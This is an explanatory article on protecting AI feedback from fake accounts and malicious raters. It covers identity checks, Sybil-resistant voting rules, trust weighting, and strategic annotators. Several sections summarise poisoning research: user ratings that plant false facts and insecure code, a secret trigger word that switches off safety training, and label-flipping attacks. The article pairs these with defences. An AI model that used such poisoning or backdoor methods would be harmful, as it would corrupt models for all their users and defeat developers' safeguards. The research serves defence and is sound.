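| Personhood credential | An issuer has given this person one credential | Anyone who cannot pass the issuer's own check | Only that the person holds a credential |
| In-person event | One body was in one place at a set time | People who cannot travel, get time off or move freely | Attendance, unless people wear masks |
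| Vouching | Other users believe the account is genuine | Newcomers and people with few connections | Social ties |

Requiring a phone number or a payment is a convenient way to tell contributors apart, but one person can pass either check many times because online services sell virtual phone numbers and card numbers. A fee that deters a poor contributor may also be trivial for a wealthy attacker. Ford says that systems that give people influence in proportion to what they spend are closer to "one dollar, one vote" than to one person, one vote.

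Official documents are harder to accumulate. But a fraudster may need to deceive or bribe only one official, and governments must replace lost papers, a process impostors can exploit. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues. A selfie with a passport is also becoming weaker evidence, because AI can fake the image and criminals can buy genuine selfies.

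Biometrics, such as fingerprints and iris scans, avoid some of these problems but are less exact than they seem. A phone compares a fingerprint with only the few stored on it, but a system meant to stop people from registering twice must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Ford calculates that if an iris scan wrongly matches two people once in 100,000 comparisons, a newcomer to a database of a billion people will match about 10,000 of them by mistake. India's Aadhaar system therefore combines two irises with ten fingerprints. It still leaves out some people, such as manual workers whose fingerprints have worn away. A biometric system also needs a central database, and people cannot change their fingerprints if someone steals it.

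Personhood credentials are meant to provide the benefit of an identity check without revealing who a person is. A person first enrols with an issuer, which checks that they are real and have not enrolled before. A government could, for example, give one credential to everybody with a tax number. Later, when the person opens an account on a website, their device uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without disclosing the information behind it. The proof shows that the person holds a valid credential that has not yet been used on that site. The person has a different pseudonym on every site, so issuers and websites cannot use the credential to connect someone's accounts, even if they cooperate. A website can still ban a credential's holder and stop them from opening another account with it.

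This design protects people's privacy when using the credential, but it does not help those who failed the enrolment check. A government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a corrupt issuer could create extra ones for itself. Adler and colleagues, many of whom worked for technology companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, therefore want several competing issuers. However, a person can then obtain one credential from each. If a website accepts five issuers, one person may be able to cast five votes. That is far better than letting one person cast five thousand, but some people could still have more votes than others.

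Ford prefers "pseudonym parties". People gather in an enclosed space before a deadline, the organisers close the entrance, and each person receives one anonymous digital token on the way out. Nobody shows identification. The organisers publish the list of tokens, and anyone who was there can check that it contains no more tokens than there were people present. The tokens expire at the next event. If many towns hold events with the same deadline, nobody can attend two and collect a second token.

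With a common deadline, some people would have to attend at three in the morning unless the hour changed between events. Dishonest organisers might also use AI-generated video to fake an event, so Ford suggests sending secret witnesses chosen by lottery from other towns. He concludes that, of the methods he examined, only pseudonym parties can plausibly meet all his aims of inclusion, equality, security and privacy. However, he helped invent the idea and calls his comparison of the alternatives informal. For a developer who wants a few hundred people to judge a chatbot, regular public gatherings may cost more than the threat justifies.

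Vouching costs much less, but while a friend can confirm that someone exists and is good at the piano, they cannot know whether that person has a second account. Some algorithms look for clusters of accounts that have many links to each other and few to the rest of the network. These can find an attacker who runs a thousand fake accounts, but not a thousand people who each have one extra account, because those accounts form no such cluster. They may also wrongly flag a small community whose members link mostly to each other.

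### Rented and sold identities

A real person can pass any of these checks and then sell access to their account. That person may have only one account, so the check's result is correct, but it doesn't show who is using the account now. Websites already face this problem with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop bots, because bots can pass them on to human workers for a fraction of a cent each. Adler and colleagues expect similar "authentication farms" to appear if credentials can be used without limits, with people verifying themselves and then handing the account to an AI agent. Short expiry dates, repeated checks and a limit on accounts per credential would make each rented identity less useful, but honest people would also have to verify themselves more often.

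Ford proposes making bought votes impossible to verify. At a pseudonym party, each person would go alone into a curtained booth, where a machine would print one real token and several fake ones. Only that person would know which was real. They could sell a fake token to a vote-buyer, who couldn't tell it was fake, and still vote as they wished. Ford described the design as work in progress.

The booth protects people who want to keep their vote, but it does much less when someone doesn't care about the result and gives the buyer every token. This indifference may be common in ratings of chatbot answers, which matter less to most people than elections do.

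### Voting rules for anonymous crowds

If a developer cannot stop people from creating extra accounts, the voting rule might still make those accounts useless. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) examine a narrow form of false-name-proofness, which covers only people who cast the same vote more than once. They also examine participation, which holds if nobody would have been better off not voting.

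Suppose Ana votes, then votes again under another name. Under a false-name-proof rule, her second vote cannot lead to a result she likes better. If the rule also satisfies participation, that vote cannot lead to a result she likes less, because the second account counts as a voter with Ana's preferences. So if she is never indifferent between two results, her second vote cannot change the outcome.

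The same reasoning applies if the second voter is a different person who agrees with Ana. A rule that meets both conditions can therefore respond to which opinions people hold, but not to how many people hold each one, so a vote of 99 to 1 has the same result as a vote of 1 to 1. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that such a rule also cannot respond to which voter holds which opinion.

No rule can meet both conditions and treat the options equally unless it uses chance. Suppose options A and B have one supporter each, and the rule picks A. If the options exchange names, a rule that treats them equally should now pick B. But each option still has one vote, so the rule must pick A again.

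Adding randomness to the voting rule does not help much. Bonifacio and Fioravanti recount a 2008 result by Vincent Conitzer, who used a stricter definition under which the extra votes need not match the voter's real opinion. The most responsive rule he found picks two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers. If even one voter disagrees, a coin toss decides. In a public vote on how an AI model should behave, someone would almost always disagree, so the outcome would almost always be random.

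More is possible when people choose any number of items from a list and judge each item separately. In earlier work, Fioravanti and Massó found rules for this case that are false-name-proof and also give nobody a reason to lie. Under these rules, an item needs either one vote or everyone's vote to be chosen. If the list contained proposed restrictions on a chatbot, one hostile person could add any restriction that needed one vote and block any that needed everyone's. Theorists have also studied votes that cost something to cast. Charging for votes makes duplicates expensive, but it brings back the objection to payments.

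### How many votes a change should need

A developer can keep ordinary majority voting and tolerate some fake votes by making it harder to change the status quo. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) describes two aims for such a rule. Safety means that fake voters cannot cause a change that the genuine voters do not want, and liveness means that genuine voters can still make changes despite the fake ones.

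Suppose a share $s$ of the votes is fake and the question is whether to replace a rule that a chatbot follows. The worst case for safety is that every fake vote supports the change. If no more than half of the genuine voters support it, the total in favour is at most

$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}=\frac{1+s}{2}.$$

If a tenth of the votes are fake, a change that receives more than 55% of all votes must have the support of most genuine voters. The organiser can get the same result by adding ten imaginary votes for the status quo to every 100 cast and requiring a simple majority of the 110.

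For liveness, the worst case is that every fake vote opposes the change. Genuine voters can then supply at most $1-s$ of the total, so they can force a change only if

$$1-s>\frac{1+s}{2},$$

which simplifies to $s<1/3$. Change becomes difficult well before that point. If every fake vote is against it, a change needs the support of about 61% of genuine voters when $s=0.1$, 75% when $s=0.2$ and 93% when $s=0.3$.

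The organiser has to estimate $s$, just as the user of a trimmed mean has to estimate the number of attackers. If the estimate is too low, fake voters can push a change through. If it is too high, they may be able to block a change that most people want, and the change may fail even if they don't vote. The rule is therefore less suitable when the status quo is in dispute. A community that objects to how a chatbot describes it would need a larger majority to correct the description than its opponents would need to keep it.

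Low turnout gives fake voters more influence because attackers can make sure all of them vote. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people voted, or roughly 4,800. Adding 2,400 fake voters would increase the electorate by less than 4%, but they would cast a third of the votes, enough to stop the genuine voters from forcing any change. A threshold based on the votes cast also cannot show whether the people who did not vote agree with those who did.

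### Weighting accounts by trust

Volunteers on Tournesol, a non-profit platform, compare YouTube videos and say which ones should be recommended more widely. The platform's scoring software, Solidago, first gives each account a trust score instead of simply admitting or refusing it. The score depends on an initial check, such as an email address from an institution the platform trusts, and on whether other trusted users vouch for the account. Each user has only a limited amount of trust to pass on, so one trusted person cannot make a thousand new accounts trustworthy.

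Solidago then converts trust into voting rights for each video. Accounts with little trust keep some influence, because newcomers would otherwise have none, but the software limits their combined extra weight. The scores still can't be combined directly, because one person may use a scale from −1 to 1 and another a scale from −10 to 10, and most people have judged only a few of the videos.

An algorithm called Mehestan deals with this problem. It shifts and stretches each person's scores to make them comparable with other people's, while limiting the effect that any one contributor has on that adjustment. It then combines the adjusted scores. If contributor $i$ has voting right $w_i$ and gives a video an adjusted score of $x_i$, the video's overall score is the value of $z$ that minimises

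$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_i w_i\,|z-x_i|.$$

The sum alone would produce a weighted median. The first term pulls the result towards zero, more strongly when $L$ is small. Because of this pull, adding a contributor with voting right $w$ can move the result by at most $Lw$ at this step, however extreme their score.

Suppose $L$ is 0.1. One fully trusted contributor with a voting right of 1 can move a video's score by at most 0.1. Forty fake accounts with voting rights of 0.05 each can together move it by at most 0.2, compared with up to 4 if they had full voting rights. The limit also means that if only five honest, fully trusted contributors have rated a video, its score cannot rise above 0.5 even if all five think it is excellent, so videos that interest a small community will tend to stay near zero.

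Weights could also make up for uneven participation. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the population but only 50 of 1,000 contributors. To give its members a fifth of the total influence, a platform would have to give each of them a weight of 4 and everyone else about 0.84. Solidago warns that such extra weight rewards people who falsely claim to belong to an under-represented group, and quotas in panel lotteries create a similar temptation. In this example, a false claim would multiply a person's influence nearly fivefold. If 50 people made false claims and the platform recalculated the weights, the real members' share of the influence would fall from 20% to 10%. The platform could demand proof of ethnicity, religion or disability, but people who have suffered for belonging to a group may be the least willing to provide it.

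## Learning from feedback when some of it is malicious

A verified contributor with only one account can still approve a dangerous answer. On a leaderboard, that false vote changes a model's ranking. If a developer trains a model on the vote, it can help change what the model tells all its users.

### From a rating to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, then gives the answer a thumbs-up. The developer stores the question, answer and rating, perhaps deletes records that look suspicious, and mixes the rest with ratings from other users and paid annotators. The developer then trains the next version of the model on this mixture and releases it to everyone. Comparisons made by paid annotators go through much the same process.

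An attacker can manipulate this process through both the question and the rating. Users cannot edit the chatbot's answer, but they can word a question to make a false answer likely and then reward that answer. The developer's filter is the last point at which anyone can easily remove a single rating, because training spreads that rating's effect across the model's parameters, along with the effects of everyone else's ratings.

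How directly a rating affects the model depends on the training method. In RLHF it changes the reward model, which then scores new answers that the attacker never sees. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It defines the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives that answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage of training, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A related method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With either method, a malicious rating acts on the language model itself.

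### How much malicious feedback it takes

Many developers have treated user ratings as low-risk, partly because everyone else's ratings should outweigh one person's. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLM Hypnosis* by simulating an ordinary user who could write prompts and rate answers but had no access to the training data. They mixed 200 malicious ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and used KTO to train an open model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

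After training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal 65% of the time in a multiple-choice test, up from 5%. The rate for a false report about the stock market rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer relying on routine benchmarks would not have noticed the attack.

Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other subjects and do not counteract them. An attacker who supplies 1% of all ratings may supply every rating on an obscure subject. A median or trimmed mean does not help in that case, because it works only if honest people have rated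 the same thing.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. At the volumes used in the main tests, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the stock market. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. The exception was computer code, where 60% of the model's programs contained the security flaw the attacker had rewarded. The researchers think it is easier to make a model prefer one familiar habit over another than to teach it a new fact. The attacker's limited access also weakened the attack. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers.

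They then repeated the attack with DPO, and the false statement about the animal appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. They call this comparable to the KTO result, which seems to overstate the similarity.

The claim that one user can change a model for all users rests on simulated feedback, small models and a developer who accepts hundreds of ratings from one person without filtering them. Hillel and colleagues did not attack a live product, and commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders cannot examine. With a limit of ten ratings per account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 200 ratings, but preventing one person from opening that many accounts would again require identity checks, with their costs.

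Earlier research on paid annotators had found RLHF harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who wanted a secret word to switch off a model's safety training. They altered part of a public set of about 42,500 comparisons and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A reward model trained on clean data picked the safer of two answers about 75% of the time. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) lowered accuracy to about 44%, worse than guessing, on prompts that contained the secret word. Accuracy on other prompts did not fall, so an ordinary test would have missed the poisoning.

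The final language model was much harder to affect. The attack needed about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, although 3% was enough if the developer trained for twice as long or the attacker targeted a single topic. During reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers that the attacker cannot label. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates some hostile labels because honest annotators disagree so often.

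They thought an attacker might find 5% impractical, even though their set-up favoured the attacker. The same annotator wrote the prompt and ranked the answers, nobody checked the labels, and the developer used the same prompts in both stages of training. Both models are now several generations old. The 5% figure also does not carry over to methods such as DPO, which skip the stage that gave the most protection.

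An attacker who chose more carefully which labels to reverse might need to reverse fewer of them. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) calculate the minimum for an annotator who can reverse labels but cannot change the prompts or answers. They study a reward model that calculates its score from a fixed list of features of each answer. Let column $i$ of the matrix $\Phi$ be the difference in features between the two answers in comparison $i$, and let $\zeta_i$ be the attacker's change to the probability of that label. Two attacks with the same value of $\Phi\zeta$ produce the same reward model, so the attacker can use whichever reverses fewer labels. For example, if the feature differences in one comparison are twice those in another, reversing the first label has the same effect as reversing two labels of the second kind.

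An attacker has more choice of which labels to reverse when comparisons greatly outnumber features. Kusaka and colleagues took an existing attack that reversed 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer, and looked for a version that reversed fewer. They tested three models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They found no reduction on a dataset of fewer than 4,000 comparisons, but the new version reversed 8% to 13% fewer labels on one of about 74,000 and 20% to 30% fewer on one of about 161,000. On the largest dataset, it also lengthened answers less than the original attack did, by 27% instead of 55% in one model.

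These reductions are modest, since even a 30% reduction leaves the attacker having to reverse 3.5% of the labels. The analysis also assumes that the attacker can see the entire dataset and choose which labels to change, while a real annotator usually sees only the comparisons the developer assigns. Still, it shows that a developer should not expect safety to grow in proportion to the dataset's size. If the features are fixed, using a richer set of them never lowers the minimum number of labels the attacker must reverse, and may raise it.

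### Filtering examples and filtering people

A developer can look for malicious labels one at a time. They train a model on most of the data, use it to predict the remaining labels, and remove any label that differs from the prediction. They then repeat this for each part of the data. Alternatively, they can count how often each contributor's labels differ from the predictions and remove all labels from contributors who differ too often.

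A single label is weak evidence of whether the person who gave it is a troll, meaning someone who deliberately gives bad labels. Suppose 950 of 1,000 contributors are honest and differ from the prediction on 10% of their labels, because of mistakes or difficult cases. The other 50 are trolls who lie often enough to differ on half of theirs. If everyone gives one label, about 95 honest people and 25 trolls will differ from the prediction, so a filter that removes those labels will remove mostly honest ones.

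If everyone gives 20 labels, a typical honest person will differ on two and a typical troll on ten. Suppose the developer removes anyone who differs on seven or more. If the errors are independent, this will remove about 47 of the 50 trolls and only two of the 950 honest people.

Using this idea to protect chatbots that learn from the public goes back to *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), work done at Meta around the release of its BlenderBot 3 chatbot. In the main experiments, the researchers trained a small classifier, with 128 million parameters, to recognise offensive messages. They divided its 200 training messages, all real, among simulated users, about ten to each. Half of the users were trolls. Standard trolls reversed 80% of their labels, while other kinds either marked every message as safe or submitted only subtly offensive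 messages labelled as safe.

The table gives the trained classifier's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. A "perfect filter" removes all the troll data and nothing else.

| Method | No trolls | Trolls reverse 80% of labels | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls submit only offensive messages, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove examples | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
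| Remove people | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove people, then examples | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect filter | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Removing people altogether worked less well than removing individual examples when the trolls reversed 80% of their labels. Those trolls still labelled a fifth of their messages correctly, and losing those labels hurt a classifier that had only 200 messages to learn from. The combined method did much better. It can use a more lenient limit for removing people because it then checks the individual labels of everyone who remains.

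All these filters made things worse when the trolls submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked them as safe. Ju and colleagues point out that the data contained no correctly labeled messages of this kind, so nothing contradicted the trolls. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* exploited the same weakness by inventing an animal. In both cases, the attacker chose to rate something unlike anything honest people had rated. Before training on unusual messages, a developer could have several randomly chosen people rate them.

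The researchers also examined 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged which messages were poor, and the researchers compared two automatic ways of finding them. A score that also used the same user's other messages worked better than one based on each message alone. This supports the method's assumption that a person who behaves badly once is likely to do so again, but it does not measure how well the method cleans up feedback, because these users had not labelled anything.

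### Learning from consistent liars

Ju and colleagues' filters use predictions from a model that learned from the same contributors. If most of them are trolls, the model learns the trolls' labels, and the filter removes the honest people. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) avoids this problem with a method from automated essay scoring, where graders differ in how strict they are. Several people label each message, and a statistical model called latent class analysis estimates how each person tends to label. The developer then works out the most likely label for each message.

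A reliable liar is as useful to this method as a reliable truth-teller. An "unsafe" label multiplies the odds that a message is unsafe by 19 if it comes from someone who labels 95% of messages correctly, and divides them by 19 if it comes from someone who labels 95% incorrectly. A label chosen by coin toss leaves the odds unchanged.

The labels alone cannot show which group is lying. They divide the messages into two sets, and the pattern would look the same if the honest people and the liars changed places. Ilagan assumes that the larger set is the safe one. This assumption is reasonable when people are labelling the output of a decent chatbot, but it could fail in a small batch, or if attackers choose which messages enter the data.

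He tested the method on 200 messages and 50 simulated users. Five users labelled each message, so each user gave about 20 labels. When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method still recovered the correct labels with high accuracy. Majority voting does badly in that situation, because trolls outnumber honest people on almost every message.

Trolls who labelled at random did more damage. When they made up 90% of users and chose 95% of their labels at random, the method was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. With only five honest users among 50, about 58% of the messages would have had no honest rater, so no method could have recovered much from the labels.

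Ilagan lacked the computing resources to compare his method directly with the filters that Ju and colleagues used. His method needs five labels for each message instead of one, and it may require users to read parts of other people's conversations. It also describes each person with only two error rates, one for safe messages and one for unsafe ones. Someone who labels honestly on every subject except one would look reliable, and the method would give their dishonest labels on that subject as much weight as their honest ones.

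### Limiting the effect of any one label

Robust training methods reduce the harm from malicious labels without trying to identify the people who gave them. Yang, Xu and Lai proposed one such method, Trim-K, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026). They first consider how much one reversed label could change the gradient that DPO uses to adjust the model.

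They work with log-linear models, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines how likely each answer is. If $v_i$ is the difference in features between the two answers in comparison $i$, reversing the label changes that comparison's gradient by exactly $\beta v_i$, whatever the model has learned so far. The size of the change, $s_i=\beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, is the same whichever answer the annotator preferred. The developer can therefore calculate before training which labels would do the most damage if reversed.

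Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest values of $s_i$, where $K$ is the maximum number of reversed labels the developer expects. Suppose $K$ is 1,000 and, out of 100,000 comparisons, 1,000 have an $s_i$ of 2 and the rest have an $s_i$ of 0.5. Without trimming, an attacker who reverses the 1,000 most sensitive labels can move the average gradient by up to 0.02. After trimming, only the less sensitive labels remain, and the attacker can move it by at most about 0.005.

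But removing honest comparisons also changes the gradient. Yang and colleagues prove that the total difference from training on all the clean data is at most

$$\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest score, and $\delta$ is the largest score left after trimming. The first fraction bounds the effect of discarding data, and the second bounds the effect of any reversed labels that remain. In the example they are 0.025 and about 0.005, for a total of 0.03.

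This total is larger than the 0.02 for ordinary DPO. The formula can never give a smaller limit than the one for ordinary DPO, because its first fraction includes the sum of the $K$ largest scores. Discarding data may do much less harm than the formula allows for, and it does none if the discarded comparisons would have pushed the model in the same average direction as the full dataset. Trim-K is therefore most attractive when the sensitive comparisons repeat what the model can learn from the rest of the data. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not show which method is best.

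They also prove that the attack's effect on the model cannot keep growing as training continues, provided the model's parameters stay within a bounded region and $K$ is at least the number of reversed labels. As with a trimmed mean, setting $K$ too high loses honest data.

In the main experiment, the researchers reversed 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons, or 30%. They describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. They measured how much each model differed from one trained on clean data using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability. When the attacker had reversed the most sensitive labels, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. A softer version, which gives comparisons less weight instead of removing them, reduced it to 0.064.

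Trimming helped less against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen target. Adding it to a simpler defence, a penalty for moving far from the starting model, lowered the divergence by a further 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118. In tests with fewer reversed labels, the defences could do more harm than the attack.

These experiments used a simple model with 384 text features, and the researchers describe their tests beyond log-linear models as preliminary. The guarantee also covers only an attacker who reverses labels in an existing dataset, not a user who writes new prompts to get false answers and then rewards them, as in *LLM Hypnosis*.

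### Honest people whom filters remove

Trim-K ignores who gave a label and which answer they preferred, but a contributor filter uses both, so it can remove honest people with unusual views. In the earlier example, suppose 40 of the 950 honest contributors belong to a community that is offended by remarks others accept, and they differ from the predictions on 40% of their labels. The rule that removes anyone who differs on seven or more of 20 labels would exclude about 30 of them.

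Collecting more labels would make this worse. If everyone gave 100 labels and the developer removed people who differed on 35 or more, the rule would exclude about 87% of the community instead of 75%. With more labels, the developer is less likely to exclude someone over a few chance mistakes but more likely to detect a real difference of opinion, and cannot tell whether that difference is dissent or an attack by counting disagreements.

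In experiments by Ju and colleagues, filtering out trolls also removed honest data. When trolls reversed 80% of their labels, the best filter found 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of what it removed came from trolls. When there were no trolls, the same filter raised the classifier's error rate only from 4% to 5%. That average increase is small, but it would not show whether the added errors fell mainly on one group. The experiments also used messages with agreed correct labels, which many questions about values lack.

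A developer could instead check whether each person gives similar ratings to similar prompts. This appears fairer to dissenters, who can hold an unpopular view consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined how such a filter would affect PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement on whether the prompt was harmful.

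Removing inconsistent annotators would teach a model to treat more requests as harmful, because the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Part of this difference may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly every prompt at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the filter would probably not exclude a recognisable social group.

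Inconsistency is also too common to be a sign of bad faith. The typical PluriHarms annotator gave ratings at least 15 points apart on 37% of the similar pairs they saw. In PRISM, another dataset of human ratings, the figure was 56%, and one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled opinion on what they are asked to rate, and form one on the spot. The study did not look at attackers, and a consistency test would not catch a troll who reversed every label. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

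Filters that rely on a model's predictions may also remove the most useful feedback, because a correction is most valuable when the model does not already know it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in a chatbot's answers and asked other models to improve them, with and without feedback that mentioned the error. In cases where only the version written with feedback fixed the error, a strong AI judge preferred that version only 55% of the time when a large model had written both versions, compared with 81% when a small model had written them.

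In similar cases from real conversations, the judge preferred the corrected version only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. These figures are less certain because an AI also decided which answers counted as corrected, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human reviewer's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test filters or malicious users, but if a model often fails to recognise a correction, developers should be cautious about deleting ratings that a model disagrees with.

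A developer can lose fewer honest contributors by reviewing the ratings of people the filter flags before excluding anyone. In the example with 20 labels each, the rule would flag about 79 people, few enough for a person to review: 47 trolls, 30 members of the community and two others. The community's disagreements would probably be mostly on messages about its members, while many of the trolls' would be scattered or would all promote one false claim. An attacker who knew this could imitate the community, but would then have to lie only about messages that the community might find offensive.

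## Voting rules that limit the gain from misreporting preferences

A filter has little chance of catching a strategic annotator, because strategic labels can look like honest ones. Someone who wants a particular answer to win may mark its strongest rival as worse than a weak answer, and some honest annotators will hold that same opinion. A developer can instead choose an aggregation rule that reduces what annotators gain by misreporting.

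### Why RLHF behaves like a Borda count

The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. RLHF annotators compare two answers at a time instead of submitting rankings, but an answer's Borda score is still the number of times they prefer it to another answer.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove that a standard reward model puts answers in the same order as their Borda scores. Let $P(i \succ j)$ be the share of annotators who prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$, and let $r_i$ be the reward model's score for answer $i$. When the scores fit the comparisons as well as possible, every answer satisfies

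$$\sum_{j\neq i} P(i\succ j)=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The left side is the answer's Borda score divided by the number of voters. The right side increases with $r_i$, so an answer with more Borda points must also have a higher reward. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards the answer with the highest reward.

The proof assumes that every pair of answers has equal weight, which is seldom true in real annotation projects. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a similar link between the Borda count and DPO, but warns that the link can fail if developers show annotators too many long or controversial answers, or give different pairs to different kinds of annotator. The data then follow a different voting rule that nobody chose.

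Kim and colleagues use an example to show how voters can exploit the Borda count. With 100 annotators and three answers, it works as follows.

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 45 | B | A | C |
| 25 | C | A | B |

If everyone is honest, A wins with 130 points to 120 for B and 50 for C. The 45 annotators who prefer B can change this by pretending to like C more than A. That moves 45 points from A to C, so B wins with 120 points to 95 for C and 85 for A.

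In RLHF, these annotators would choose C over A whenever they compared the two. They could still answer every comparison between A and B honestly, and 55 of the 100 annotators would still prefer A. Only eleven of the 45 need to lie for B to win, since A then has 119 points and B still has 120.

The trick can also backfire. If the 30 supporters of A respond by ranking C above B, the totals become 125 for C, 90 for B and 85 for A, so C wins even though 75 people think it is the worst answer.

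### What no voting rule can avoid

A different rule would stop this particular lie but reward others. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards a voter for lying. As An and Du summarise it, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers all rules that do not use chance and under which at least three options can win, except dictatorships, which always pick one particular voter's favourite.

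With only two options, majority voting gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences, because the only possible lie is to vote for the option they like less. Adding a third option can make misreporting useful, since a voter can use it to push down a rival to their favorite.

The theorem guarantees only that a useful lie exists for some set of votes. Such cases may be rare, and a voter may not be able to find the lie. The supporters of B needed a rough idea of how everyone else would vote, and a paid annotator who sees a few hundred comparisons and no totals may not have one. Organised groups and people who can study published results are more likely to have one.

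In 1977, Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that use chance. Any such rule that is strategyproof must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either lets one voter decide or can only choose between two fixed options. The best-known example is random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and picks that voter's favourite. Voters have no reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter wants it to name their real favourite.

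### What strategyproof training costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these results to training. In the paper's setup, each of $k$ annotators labels a fixed set of comparisons and cares only about how the finished model behaves. An annotator's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as humour or accuracy. The developer wants to maximise the annotators' average reward, which the paper calls social welfare.

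In one of their examples, one annotator values only humour and another values only accuracy. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on accuracy. If both annotators report honestly, A wins with a total value of 1, against 0.75 for B. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike accuracy as much as he likes humour, the two reports on accuracy cancel out and B wins on humour alone. The first annotator's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

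A single liar can do far more damage in the worst case. Suppose nine annotators care about accuracy, each with a ninth of the maximum strength the method allows, and a tenth cares only about some feature that answer A lacks and answer B barely has. Answer A is accurate. Answer B is useless to the other nine but full of bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the tenth annotator claims to care about bullet points at the maximum strength, B scores slightly higher than A. Choosing B reduces social welfare almost to zero and benefits the liar only slightly.

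An annotator can exaggerate a preference just by choosing more consistently than his real preference would lead him to, because the method infers strength of feeling from how consistently people choose. For example, the nine honest annotators might choose A in about 53% of comparisons, while the liar chooses B in 73%.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this result for one existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates each annotator's reward function and maximises the total. The result depends on the honest annotators having weak preferences. If all nine had cared about accuracy at full strength, they would have outweighed the liar nine to one. The example rules out a general guarantee for that method, but it does not show that one dishonest person can ruin any RLHF project.

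Making a method strategyproof can reduce the welfare it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method will in some cases achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, where $k$ is the number of annotators. That is 10% with ten annotators and 1% with 100.

The proof turns an election into a training problem with one prompt, where each candidate is a possible answer. An annotator's favourite answer is worth 1 to them, their second choice just under 1, and the others almost nothing. A training method that is strategyproof in this situation is also a strategyproof voting rule, and Gibbard's results show that very few such rules are possible.

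If the method can only choose between two fixed answers, everyone may want a different one and find both nearly worthless. If it always follows one annotator, that annotator's favourite may be worthless to the rest, while the annotator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method then produces a total reward of 1 when it could have produced almost $k$.

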